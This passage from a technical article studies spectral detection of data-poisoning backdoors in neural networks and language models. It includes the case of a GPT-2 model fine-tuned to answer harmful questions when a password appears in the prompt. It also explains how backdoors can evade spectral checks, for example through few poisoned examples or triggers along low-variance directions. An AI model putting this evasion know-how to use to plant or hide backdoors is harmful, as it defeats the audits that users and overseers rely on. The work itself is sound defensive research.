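A defender who knew the direction could detect a much smaller shift, about 1.6, by measuring the variance along it, because a shift of that size adds three standard errors. The threshold rises to 6.1 when the defender has to search all 4,096 dimensions. Measuring the length of an activation vector helps little, because noise alone has a length of about 64 here, and a perpendicular shift of 6.1 raises it only to 64.3.

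A shift of 9.2 gives $s=2$. The eigenvalue is then $3\times1.40=4.20$, clearly above the edge. The squared overlap is only 0.57, so the eigenvector the defender finds is 41 degrees away from the attacker's direction.

### More data can help or hurt

Collecting more data from the same source lowers the threshold if the share of poisoned examples stays the same, but adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples raises it. In the table, the shift stays at 9.2 while the data varies.

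| Poisoned / all examples | Extra variance $s$ | Threshold $\sqrt q$ | Upper edge | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Smallest visible shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 / 5,125 | 2.00 | 0.89 | 3.59 | 4.20 | 0.57 | 6.1 |
| 500 / 20,500 | 2.00 | 0.45 | 2.09 | 3.30 | 0.86 | 4.3 |
| 2,500 / 102,500 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 3.06 | 0.97 | 2.9 |
| 125 / 20,125 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 2.106 | 2.115 | 0.18 | 8.5 |
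| 125 / 100,125 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.45 | at the edge | 0 | 12.7 |

If $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and the fraction is small, the condition for visibility is roughly

$$d^2>\frac{\sqrt{pn}}{k}.$$

At a constant fraction, $k$ grows with $n$ and the smallest visible shift falls as the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. At constant $k$, it rises as the fourth root. A defender therefore gains by narrowing the search. If the 125 poisoned examples share a class with only 1,000 clean ones, a shift of 4.4 is enough, which is one reason to test each class separately, as Tran and colleagues do. (They prove a separation condition of their own for their method.)

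The formula also implies that with 5,000 clean examples and a shift of 9.2, the spike disappears into the bulk if an attacker uses fewer than about 54 poisoned examples. This limit applies to the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Methods that use additional assumptions, for example that the direction involves only a few neurons, can sometimes detect the direction with fewer poisoned examples.

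### Detecting, locating and sorting

A defender may want only to detect a spike, or to recover its direction, or to identify the individual poisoned examples. To identify them, the defender scores each example by its projection onto the found direction. The average scores of the poisoned and clean examples then differ by $d$ times the cosine of the angle between the found and true directions. The next table applies the formulas to 125 poisoned examples among 5,125. Its last column assumes a cut-off low enough to catch 90% of the poisoned examples.

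| Shift $d$ | $s$ | Top eigenvalue | Squared overlap | Difference in scores | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.59 (edge) | 0 | 0 | 4,500 |
| 6.5 | 1.0 | 3.60 | 0.11 | 2.2 | about 940 |
| 7.1 | 1.2 | 3.67 | 0.27 | 3.7 | about 42 |
| 9.2 | 2.0 | 4.20 | 0.57 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 13.0 | 4.0 | 6.00 | 0.79 | 11.5 | 0 |

At $s=1$ the spike is above the threshold, but the predicted eigenvalue is barely higher than the 5% Tracy-Widom cut-off of 3.595, so a test could easily miss it. The transition is sharp only for infinitely large matrices, and Baik and colleagues derived separate distributions for spikes close to the critical value. By $s=2$ the eigenvalue is 0.61 above the edge and varies randomly by only a few hundredths, so a test would not miss it.

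Recovering the direction is harder than detecting that one was planted. If a defender at $s=2$ tries to disable the backdoor by deleting the found direction from every activation, the part of the shift perpendicular to that direction remains. Its length is $9.2\times\sqrt{1-0.57}$, or 6.0 noise standard deviations, and the network may well still respond to it.

In the same row, the scores separate the two groups almost perfectly even though the direction is 41 degrees off, because rare poison is visible only when the shift is very large. If half of the 5,125 examples were poisoned, a shift of only 2.8 would produce the same $s$, eigenvalue and overlap. The average scores of the two groups would then differ by 2.1, and a cut-off midway between them would put 14% of the examples in the wrong group. More data could improve the direction but would not increase the shift, so the error would never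 fall below about 8%. Sorting is the most demanding goal in that it requires both a good enough direction and a shift that is large compared with the noise in a single example.

### Can an invisible spike carry a working attack?

The threshold would matter less if every poison too weak to show in the spectrum also failed as an attack. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, analyse a simple case where this can be checked. Their data are pure Gaussian noise, with half the examples labelled +1 and half −1. They add a fixed shift, the trigger, to a fraction of the −1 examples, relabel these as +1, and fit a linear regression. The attack succeeds on a triggered input if the regression's output is positive, which would happen half the time without poisoning.

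Without regularisation, the average output for a triggered input is $s/(1+s)$, where $s=\varepsilon d^2$ is almost exactly the spike in the covariance. The attack therefore gets stronger smoothly from $s=0$, with no threshold, while the eigenvalue stays at the edge until $s$ passes $\sqrt q$. Granziol and Flynn's formula for this output has an extra factor of 2, which cannot be right because a very strong trigger would then produce an output of 2 when every poisoned label is 1. The corresponding result in a follow-up, *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), by Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, does not include the factor.

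With 2,500 poisoned examples out of 102,500 and a spike exactly at the threshold, the corrected formulas give a success rate of about 78%. If the attacker doubles the trigger's strength at test time, the rate rises to about 94%. So even in a linear model, a backdoor can work fairly well without producing an outlier.

Targeted poisoning can add an outlier to the data covariance in linear regression. In Granziol and Flynn's model of noise plus a fixed shift, this happens whenever $\varepsilon d^2$ exceeds $\sqrt q$. Their argument that targeted poisoning should add no outliers therefore does not hold in general. It relies on a small poisoned fraction and a shift much smaller than the distances between class averages.

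They recommend a different matrix, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input, which describes how the loss curves as the input changes. In a regression with one output, this matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the regression weights. They prove that the weights lean towards the attacker's direction on average, but the lean can be very slight. In the 125-example case at $s=2$, the cosine between the unregularised weights and the true direction is only about 0.04, because fitted noise makes up nearly all of the weight vector's length. The top eigenvector of the covariance matrix has a cosine of 0.76 with the true direction.

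### What happens in trained networks

Granziol and Flynn's experiments match the linear theory when the model is simple and many training examples are poisoned. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they marked 10% of the images outside the target class with a small cross and trained a single-layer classifier. The cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian. Removing that component from the inputs disabled most of the backdoor and reduced accuracy only slightly.

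The agreement weakens in deeper networks. In a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, as the poisoned fraction was lowered, the gap between the top eigenvalue and the rest vanished well before the attack stopped working, and so did the eigenvector's overlap with the trigger. At one learning rate, the attack still succeeded 77% of the time with 0.1% of the images poisoned. ImageNet, a much larger image collection, showed the same pattern, with a blurrier picture of the trigger.

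Granziol and Flynn also fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to answer harmful questions when the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor". In the top eigenvector, the pieces of the password rose from ranks between 30,000 and 49,000 to ranks between 57 and 97. Someone who already knew the password would see a big change, but anyone else would start with the highest-ranked tokens, such as "assium" and "chemicals", which had weights up to 40 times as large. Granziol and Flynn say their theory does not extend to deep networks.

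In the follow-up, Flynn and colleagues separate the trigger's strength in training from its strength at test time. They show that strengthening the training trigger eventually makes the attack worse, because the model can then fit the poisoned examples with very little weight on the trigger. In the simplest case, with no regularisation and little difference between the classes, the weight along the trigger is $\varepsilon d/(1+\varepsilon d^2)$, which peaks at $\varepsilon d^2=1$. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, because the peak is usually above the visibility threshold when the aspect ratio is below 1 and the poisoned fraction is small, though only just in the 125-example case. In a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, attack success also rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger.

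This reassurance depends on the noise having equal variance in every direction. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that, when the variances differ, the most damaging trigger lies along the direction in which clean data vary least. The ResNet-18 attacks were also most effective along low-variance directions. Suppose the clean variance is 0.2 along such a direction and 1 elsewhere, and poisoning adds 1 along that direction. The variance there rises sixfold to 1.2, but that exceeds the surrounding noise by only 0.2, well below the 0.894 needed in the worked case, so no eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

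## Why the noise baseline fails in trained networks and what can replace it

The Marchenko-Pastur law assumes independent entries, independent samples, equal variance in every direction, and no extremely large values. The spike formulas also assume that real structure occupies only a few directions. Clean networks generally violate all five assumptions, so a test against pure noise flags them as readily as tampered ones.

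### Weights after training

Before training, a network's weights are independent random numbers, and their spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law closely. Training adjusts the weights together, which makes them correlated. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the result in a range of published image classifiers, using the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ (the squared singular values of the weight matrix). LeNet5, a small and old network, had a noise-like bulk and a few spikes. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and nearly every other large network they examined, the eigenvalues tailed off gradually over a wide range, with no edge between noise and signal. They call these spectra heavy-tailed, and sort all the shapes they found into five phases and a degenerate sixth:

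| Phase | Shape of the spectrum | Edge to test against |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | The Marchenko-Pastur law fits all of it | Clear |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues lie at or just above the edge | Clear, but eigenvalues near it are ambiguous |
| Bulk and spikes | A few eigenvalues lie far above a noise-like bulk | Clear |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk spreads past any edge one can fit | Rough |
| Heavy-tailed | Eigenvalues decay gradually over the whole range | None |
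| Rank-collapse | A large group of eigenvalues is at zero | Not applicable |

Ordinary training settings can determine whether a network's eigenvalue spectrum is in the random-like or heavy-tailed phase. When Martin and Mahoney reduced the batch size from 500 to 2, the spectrum of a small version of AlexNet changed from random-like to heavy-tailed, and the network's accuracy on new images improved. Two clean models that differ only in batch size can therefore have very different numbers of outliers.

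Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, dispute that the tails follow a power law. They estimated the exponent from successive stretches of the tail. A power law should give a steady value, but for most networks the estimate varied. They also found that much of the spectrum still looks random after training. In a network with 512 neurons per hidden layer, the gaps between neighbouring singular values followed Wigner's formula. Most singular vectors had the Gaussian components expected of random directions, and the only exceptions were those with the largest singular values.

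These findings conflict less than they seem to. As the stock market studies showed, the gap statistics are a poor guide to the overall shape of a spectrum, so a matrix can pass that test and still have a gradual tail. Any gradual tail blurs the edge, so it matters little to a defender whether the tail is exactly a power law. Thamm and colleagues had to fit both the noise variance and the upper edge to the trained spectrum, which gives an auditor the same freedom in fitting them as in the stock data.

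A random-looking bulk can also contain learned information. Martin and Mahoney note that a good Marchenko-Pastur fit means only that any signal is too weak to see in the spectrum. Thamm and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that learns to copy another network with random weights. A perfect copy would pass every test of randomness, although all its weights were learned.

### Small singular values

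Spectral tests usually focus on the largest singular values. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found in *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) that this can miss important structure in three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In a rectangular matrix, the singular values of pure noise fall in a band whose lower edge is above zero. For BERT's up-projection matrices, which are 3,072 by 768, this band should run from 0.5 to 1.5 in suitable units. Trained matrices of this kind had outliers both above and below the band. The singular vectors of these outliers also lined up with the main directions of the layer's activations, while those inside the band mostly did not.

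Staats and colleagues set a tenth of the singular values to zero at a time to measure what each part of the spectrum contributes. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage. In Pythia's up- and down-projection matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths.

They then fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the smallest singular values after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy, whereas removing them before made little difference. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these values. The comparison is not quite even, because a model that loses them before fine-tuning can recover during it. Still, a backdoor that an attacker adds by fine-tuning may not appear among the largest singular values of the full matrix, which is another reason to subtract the base model's weights first.

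The noise baseline works better for some matrices than for others. In all three models, the attention-output matrices, which process the results of the attention step, stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur law. An outlier in one of these matrices would be more surprising than one in a query matrix, where clean models have many. But it would not prove tampering, because the attention-output matrix in one deeper block of Pythia also had learned structure at the top of its spectrum.

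### Activation variances and power laws

The covariance eigenvalues of activations often follow an approximate power law, with the $j$-th largest proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) measured these eigenvalues for CIFAR-10 images passed through three kinds of network, before and after training. Every layer's spectrum was close to a power law between the 11th and the 200th eigenvalue. The exponent $\alpha$ was 1.35 for the raw images and between 1.40 and 1.53 for the last layers of the trained networks.

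Much of this pattern comes from the data. Paquette and colleagues prove that a layer of random weights preserves the exponent of its input, up to a logarithmic factor. Their proof covers Gaussian data and polynomial activation functions, and their experiments suggest the result holds more widely. For language, *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law from word frequencies. A few tokens are very common and most are rare, and the covariance of their embedding vectors inherits this imbalance.

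The noise baseline can flag many directions in a layer that no one has tampered with. Suppose a clean layer has 1,000 dimensions and its variances follow a power law with an exponent of 1.3. If we scale the variances to average 1, the largest is about 285 and the median about 0.09. With 10,000 independent samples, the Marchenko-Pastur edge for unit variance is 1.73, and about 50 of the true variances exceed it. An auditor might use the median as the noise variance instead, because large eigenvalues inflate the average. The edge then falls to 0.15, and about 330 directions exceed it.

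A standard power law is not a suitable replacement for the Marchenko-Pastur law because its exponent is not stable enough. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that in transformer language models the exponent rises with depth and falls during training. In Paquette and colleagues' ResNet-20, by contrast, no layer's exponent exceeded 1.34 at initialisation, and the last layer's had risen to 1.40 after training. Model size also affects where the exponent is measured. *Spectral Lens* (2026), which compares language models of 12, 36 and 48 layers, measures it further down the spectrum in larger models, because they have learned more directions and the unlearned tail begins later.

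### Dominant dimensions and massive activations

In language models, a few individual dimensions have far more variance than the rest. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The dimension with the most variance held about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17%, and the top five together held about 19%. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, 9% of the total is 369 times the average variance per dimension. The top eigenvalue is at least as large as the variance along any single dimension, so it must also be at least 369 times the average, well above the noise edge of 3.63 times the average for 5,000 samples.

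Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few individual activation values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occurred in two fixed dimensions, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or line break. They barely depended on the input and acted as constant offsets that the model needed to function. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a common definition of a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median.

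A massive activation can dominate a covariance matrix even if it is rare. If one token in 500 has a value of 400 in some dimension, and the variance is otherwise 1, the formula for poisoned examples gives an extra variance of about 320 along that dimension. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with massive activations there. In other models, explaining that much variance took hundreds of directions. Excluding the starting token and the first punctuation mark removes many of these values, but could miss an effect that appears only at those positions.

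Clean models can contain a mechanism that looks like a trigger. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in six models to a single input dimension of one early layer. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is dimension 894. For the first token of a random sequence, its value was 8.8, while every other dimension was below 2 in magnitude. They also fed the layer random vectors. When they moved the largest value into dimension 894, the output contained massive activations of up to about 400, but moving it into dimension 0 or 1742 produced none. Almost the whole effect passes through one column of a weight matrix, so one condition switches on one large, fixed output. An auditor who found this without knowing about massive activations might reasonably suspect a backdoor.

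### Tokens are not independent samples

A tester who needs 10,000 samples from a language model will usually take activations at many positions in the same texts. Neighbouring positions share a topic, a sentence and often a phrase, so their activations are correlated. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this correlation in five models from the Gemma, Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Summed over all distances between tokens, it grew with depth in every family.

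Correlated samples widen the noise band because they make accidental correlations larger. If each dimension has a correlation $\rho(\tau)$ with itself $\tau$ tokens later, the variance of an accidental correlation rises from $1/n$ to $\mu/n$, where

$$\mu=\sum_{\tau}\rho(\tau)^2$$

and the sum runs over all positive and negative distances, including zero. The data then behave roughly like $n/\mu$ independent samples, the effective sample size. For example, suppose that neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.82 and that this decays exponentially, to 0.3 after six tokens. Then $\mu$ is 5, and 10,000 tokens are worth about 2,000.

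In a layer of 1,000 dimensions, 10,000 independent tokens give an upper edge of $(1+\sqrt{0.1})^2=1.73$ for the noise eigenvalues. If the tokens are correlated and amount to only 2,000 effective samples, the edge is $(1+\sqrt{0.5})^2=2.91$. Using the first edge would then falsely flag the noise eigenvalues between 1.73 and 2.91, which on this approximation are about 180 of the 1,000. The Tracy-Widom correction would give them tiny p-values, because it also assumes independent samples.

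Even 2.91 is too low. According to *Eigenvalue density of empirical covariance matrix for correlated samples*, the reduced-sample approximation becomes noticeably inaccurate once the aspect ratio exceeds 0.1, which is its value here. For exponentially decaying correlations the exact edge is the smallest value of

$$q\,x+\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2-2\mu x+1}}$$

over $x>\mu+\sqrt{\mu^2-1}$. With $q=0.1$ and $\mu=5$ this gives 3.22. With ten times as many tokens, the approximate and exact edges nearly agree, at 1.50 and 1.52.

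Correlations that last for a whole document cause a different problem. Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text and found that some correlation remained, because each text has its own average activation. If the 10,000 tokens come from ten documents of 1,000 tokens each, and any two tokens in the same document have a correlation of only 0.1, the ten document averages produce nine eigenvalues near 11, far above either edge. Taking every tenth token would not help, because the correlation does not fall with distance.

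Subtracting each document's average removes these spikes. But if a trigger near the start of a document shifts the activations for the rest of it, the subtraction also removes most of that shift. Taking one token from each document is safer because it makes the samples close to independent, but it requires 10,000 documents instead of ten.

### What the outliers do

Some of the outliers in clean networks have known functions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traced the dominant dimensions in the last layers of language models to predicting frequent words. Work on compression suggests that outliers mostly carry what a network has learned.

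Ettori's *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* describes a method that uses the noise baseline to make networks smaller. It computes the covariance of a layer's activations, keeps the directions whose eigenvalues lie above the Marchenko-Pastur bulk and discards the rest. The reduced network then learns to imitate the larger one, and the procedure repeats. Ettori reports that the networks become much smaller and keep their accuracy. This suggests that most outliers don't come from an attacker or from sampling accidents, because a network rebuilt from such directions should perform badly.

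The retraining weakens this evidence somewhat. The result shows that a network can relearn its task within the outlier directions, but not that the discarded directions were useless, and the small singular values of fine-tuned BERT are a reason to doubt that they were. Staats and colleagues provide complementary evidence from removal experiments, in which deleting the largest singular values brought BERT's accuracy close to random guessing. Together, these results make "above the noise edge" a poor criterion for deletion. They also suggest that this kind of compression would preserve a backdoor strong enough to produce a spike.

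### Choosing another baseline

Several methods replace the Marchenko-Pastur edge with more realistic baselines, but only those that use a trusted reference compare a tampered network with an untampered one.

| Baseline | What the tester needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised law for correlated noise | An estimate of how correlations between samples decay | Is this eigenvalue larger than correlated noise would produce? |
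| Shuffled or sign-flipped data | The data, and computing time for repeated decompositions | Do the dimensions vary together more than by chance? |
| ScreeNOT | The data, and an upper limit on the number of real directions | Which directions help to reconstruct the signal? |
| Network at initialisation | The starting weights or their distribution | What has training changed? |
| Trusted data or models | Clean examples, or clean models of the same kind | How does the suspect differ from something untampered? |

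The **generalised law** models the data as $C^{1/2}ZA^{1/2}$, where $Z$ is independent noise, $C$ describes correlations between dimensions and $A$ describes correlations between samples. *Applying Free Random Variables to Random Matrix Analysis of Financial Data* derives the spectrum for exponentially decaying correlations and checks it against 4,000 simulated matrices. *Robust Scaling in Human Brain Dynamics* (2025) uses the same model for brain recordings. The spectrum takes little compute once $A$ is known, and setting $C$ to the identity gives a noise edge such as the 3.22 above.

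The model assumes that every direction has the same correlation over time, which is doubtful for language models. Cagnetta and Acevedo split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, which finds directions that are each active on only a few tokens. Removing one persistent feature from the stretches of text where it was active reduced the correlation there by 3 to 13%, while removing an active feature that did not persist changed it by less than 1%. So a persistent feature has fewer effective samples than the average suggests, and its eigenvalue is more likely to exceed the edge by chance.

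Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates the noise spectrum from the data. In its permutation form, the tester centres the data matrix and shuffles each column separately, so that every dimension keeps its values but loses its relation to the others. Repeating this perhaps 100 times gives a range for each ranked eigenvalue, and the tester keeps the real eigenvalues that exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones at the same rank. A variant randomly flips the sign of each entry instead, leaving its size and position unchanged, which is useful when some tokens have much larger activations than others.

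Both procedures work when dimensions have unequal variance, but ordinary shuffling and sign flips destroy the correlation between neighbouring tokens. In the example above, shuffling would give an edge near 1.73 instead of 3.22. Shifting each column along the text by a different random distance, wrapping the end round to the start, preserves most of that correlation.

Strong directions can also hide weak ones. A dimension with 369 times the average variance keeps that variance after shuffling, so the largest shuffled eigenvalue is always at least 369 times the average. Comparing eigenvalues of the same rank, such as the second real one with the second shuffled one, reduces the problem, as does rescaling every dimension to variance 1. Martin and Mahoney point out a related problem with shuffling a weight matrix: the shuffled matrix includes the variance of the spikes, so its variance is higher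 than that of the real bulk and the edge of its spectrum is too far out.

**Adaptive thresholds.** ScreeNOT, by the statisticians David Donoho, Matan Gavish and Elad Romanov, sets a threshold without requiring the user to specify the noise distribution. The user supplies an upper limit $k$ on the number of real directions. The method replaces the $k$ largest singular values with values extrapolated from those just below, and treats the result as noise. It then computes the threshold that minimises the error in reconstructing the signal.

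This threshold is higher than the noise edge. For independent noise in a square matrix, scaled so that the edge is 2, the threshold is $4/\sqrt3$, or about 2.31. A spike at 2.1 would be real, but its estimated direction would be so inaccurate that including it would make the reconstruction worse. A defender who only wants to know whether a planted direction exists should not discard that spike. ScreeNOT also needs the signal to have few directions and the noise to have a definite edge. With a power-law spectrum, there is no natural value for $k$, and the result can depend heavily on the choice.

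For weights, a baseline from the network at initialisation is easy to obtain, because anyone who knows the original random distribution can draw a fresh matrix from it, as Thamm and colleagues did. Comparing the trained weights with this matrix shows what training changed, including everything the network legitimately learned. Some of the change is not learned structure. Training had shrunk some of Llama's weights, for example, so Staats and colleagues had to fit the noise variance separately for each matrix.

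For activations, the tester runs the same data through a network with random weights. This baseline is better than pure noise because the random network's activations inherit the power law of the data, as Paquette and colleagues showed. But the random network lacks the massive activations and persistent features that training creates, so these would again look suspicious.

**Trusted data.** With a clean data set, a tester can run both it and the suspect data through the same model. The next step is whitening, which rescales the activations so that the clean set has variance 1 in every direction. (If the clean set might contain some poison, this step needs a robust version.) If the two sets come from the same distribution, power laws and dominant dimensions cancel, and the upper edge for the suspect data is

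$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{q+r-qr}}{1-r}\right)^2,$$

where $q$ is the aspect ratio of the suspect data and $r$, which must be below 1, is that of the clean data.

Whitening helps detect the low-variance trigger that the ordinary test missed, because it turns the trigger's rise in variance from 0.2 to 1.2 into a rise from 1 to 6. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 independent samples in each set, the upper edge of the noise spectrum is 2.55, so the trigger would be plainly visible.

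Estimating the variances requires much more data. The edge was 1.73 when we knew the true variances and is 2.55 when we estimate them. If correlation reduces each set of 10,000 tokens to 2,000 effective samples, the edge rises to about 14. The trigger's eigenvalue is then about 16.5, which is still above the edge, but the smallest detectable increase in variance rises from 1.6-fold to 3.7-fold.

The clean data must also resemble the suspect data in content. Chakraborty and colleagues computed the participation ratio, a measure of how evenly variance is spread over the eigenvalues, on two collections of instructions and one of Wikipedia articles. For the same model, the ratio differed by up to a factor of three across these datasets. Comparing suspect customer conversations with clean encyclopedia text would therefore reveal many differences unrelated to poisoning.

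If only the weights are available, the reference has to be one or more clean models. A tester can compare both eigenvalues and directions if the models are fine-tunes of the same base model, but only eigenvalues if they were trained separately from scratch. The training settings should match as closely as possible, because changing only the number of examples per update changed Martin and Mahoney's spectra considerably. One clean model is rarely enough, because a single comparison cannot show how much clean models differ from each other. Khilar estimated that variation from five clean fine-tunes, though a standard deviation from five models is itself uncertain by about a third.

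## Finding poisoned training examples in a model's activations

A defender who has the training data can look for the poisoned examples, remove them and retrain the model. Tran and colleagues published the standard spectral method for this in 2018. Later methods detect far weaker poisoning, but most change only one or two steps of the 2018 method.

### The top-direction method

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the usual way, and the network acquires the backdoor. The next steps apply to each class label separately:

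1. Run every training example with that label through the network and record its activation $h_i$ at one chosen layer.
2. Subtract the average activation $\bar h$ for that label.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$, the direction of greatest variance.
4. Give each example the score $\left((h_i-\bar h)^\top v\right)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
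5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender thinks plausible.

The score has to be squared because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the poisoned examples can be at either end of the range of unsquared scores. Finally, the defender trains a new network from random starting weights on the remaining data.

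Examining each label separately suits the usual attack, in which, for example, marked aeroplanes are labelled "bird". The bird class then contains two groups, and the network recognises the birds by their appearance and the aeroplanes by the mark. Training strengthens whatever predicts the label, so the groups move apart in the later layers. They are not separated at the input, and when Tran and colleagues applied the method directly to the pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Simpler scores did not work well either. For example, the lengths of clean and poisoned activation vectors overlapped substantially.

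### A condition that guarantees separation

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about when this works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average clean and poisoned activations, and suppose that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples is poisoned and

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then there is a cut-off for the score such that fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples are above it and fewer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones are below it.

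The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture. With $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$, it is

$$\Sigma=(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The variance along $\Delta$ is at least $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2$, and the variance along $v$ is at least as large because $v$ is the top direction. The first two terms contribute at most $\sigma^2$, so the rest must come from the overlap between $v$ and $\Delta$. Under the lemma's condition, $v$ is then within about 35 degrees of $\Delta$. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much of any distribution can lie far from its mean, so projecting onto $v$ separates most clean examples from most poisoned ones.

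This condition is much stricter than the one for an eigenvalue to leave the noise band. With unit variance, the poison must add a variance of about 6 along $\Delta$ to satisfy the lemma, but only $\sqrt q$ to bring an eigenvalue to the edge of the band. For 125 poisoned examples among 5,125 in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, these thresholds correspond to shifts of 15.7 and 6.1 noise standard deviations. The lemma requires a larger shift because it holds for any distributions with bounded variance.

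It also assumes unlimited data. A finite-sample version replaces the 6 with 10, which raises the required shift to 20.2, and needs on the order of $p\log n/\varepsilon$ examples. If the unspecified constant were 1, that would be about 2.5 million examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 per class.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee allows about half of the poison to remain after removing 1.5 times as many examples as were poisoned. This would happen if the highest scores belonged to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples, which is about as many examples as there are poisoned ones. Such cases are rare in real activations. The lemma is also of little use when $\varepsilon$ is near one half, because the overall average is then midway between the groups and both get similar squared scores.

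The condition doesn't seem to hold in Tran and colleagues' examples. The bound $\sigma^2$ has to cover the largest variance among clean activations, which was about 285 for their bird class. Assuming their published figures describe 500 added aeroplanes, the poison shifted the activations by about 68 units, but the lemma requires 137. For marked cars labelled as cats, the shift was about 81 and the lemma requires 117. The scores still separated clearly in their plots, so the lemma explains why the method can work but doesn't reliably predict when it will.

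### What the method achieved on CIFAR-10

Poisoning raised the top singular value in both of these examples, from 1,194 to 1,613 for birds and from 1,017 to 1,884 for cats. The new second values, 1,207 for birds and 1,031 for cats, were close to the old top values, and the new third values were close to the old second ones. The poison seems to have created a new top direction and moved the existing ones down a place.

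For the main experiment, Tran and colleagues chose eight pairs of classes, four by hand and four at random. For each pair, they marked images from one class with a coloured pixel, an X or an L, and added enough of them to the other class to equal 5% or 10% of its size. They took activations from a late layer of a residual network, the one that gave the best results on average.

One round of removal eliminated every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained. After retraining, the networks assigned triggered images to the attacker's class at most 0.8 percentage points more often than a cleanly trained network did, and accuracy on ordinary images was still 92 to 93%. The 57 images left in the worst run were too few to restore the backdoor. A defender therefore doesn't always need to find every poisoned example, though the number they can safely miss depends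 on the attack.

Tran and colleagues also merged cats and dogs into one class of pets to test whether more variety within a class would hide the poison. The method still removed every poisoned image in all eight runs that targeted this class. However, this was a mild test, because two kinds of animal vary less than the text in a large collection.

### When ordinary variation hides the poison

The method breaks down when there are fewer poisoned examples. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, repeated the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of poison, and compared the top-direction method with one of their own:

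| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by top direction | Attack success afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% | 30 | 0% |

With roughly 64 to 256 poisoned images, the attack often works, and the top-direction method removes too little poison to stop it, or none. In two rows of the table, the attack succeeded more often after the defence than before it. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the defence removing clean images, but with 125 poisoned images, removing them raises the poisoned share only from 2.44% to 2.53%. They retrained each network once, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause.

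The method fails because the direction of highest variance need not be the one that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Suppose clean activations have a variance of 20 along a direction that reflects the image background, and poisoning raises the variance along the attacker's direction from 0.5 to 2.5. The method then scores images by their background and removes the most extreme ones, nearly all of which are clean. Hayase and colleagues report that the separating direction often had low variance in their data.

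### Whitening without a trusted data set

Whitening by the clean variances would make this poison visible, but the defender here has no trusted data to measure them with. Whitening by the covariance of the suspect data hides the poison, because that covariance already includes it. Dividing 20 by 20 and 2.5 by 2.5 gives a variance of 1 in both directions, so the poison no longer stands out.

SPECTRE estimates the clean covariance from the contaminated data. It first projects the activations onto their top $k$ singular vectors, typically a few dozen out of 4,096. Then it applies a robust estimator, which relies on the clean data being roughly Gaussian. For Gaussian data, one can predict the variance of any quadratic function of the activations. The estimator finds the quadratic function whose variance most exceeds the prediction, discards the examples where that function is most extreme, recomputes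 the covariance and repeats until the excess is small. A similar procedure estimates the clean mean. SPECTRE then scores every example, including those discarded during estimation.

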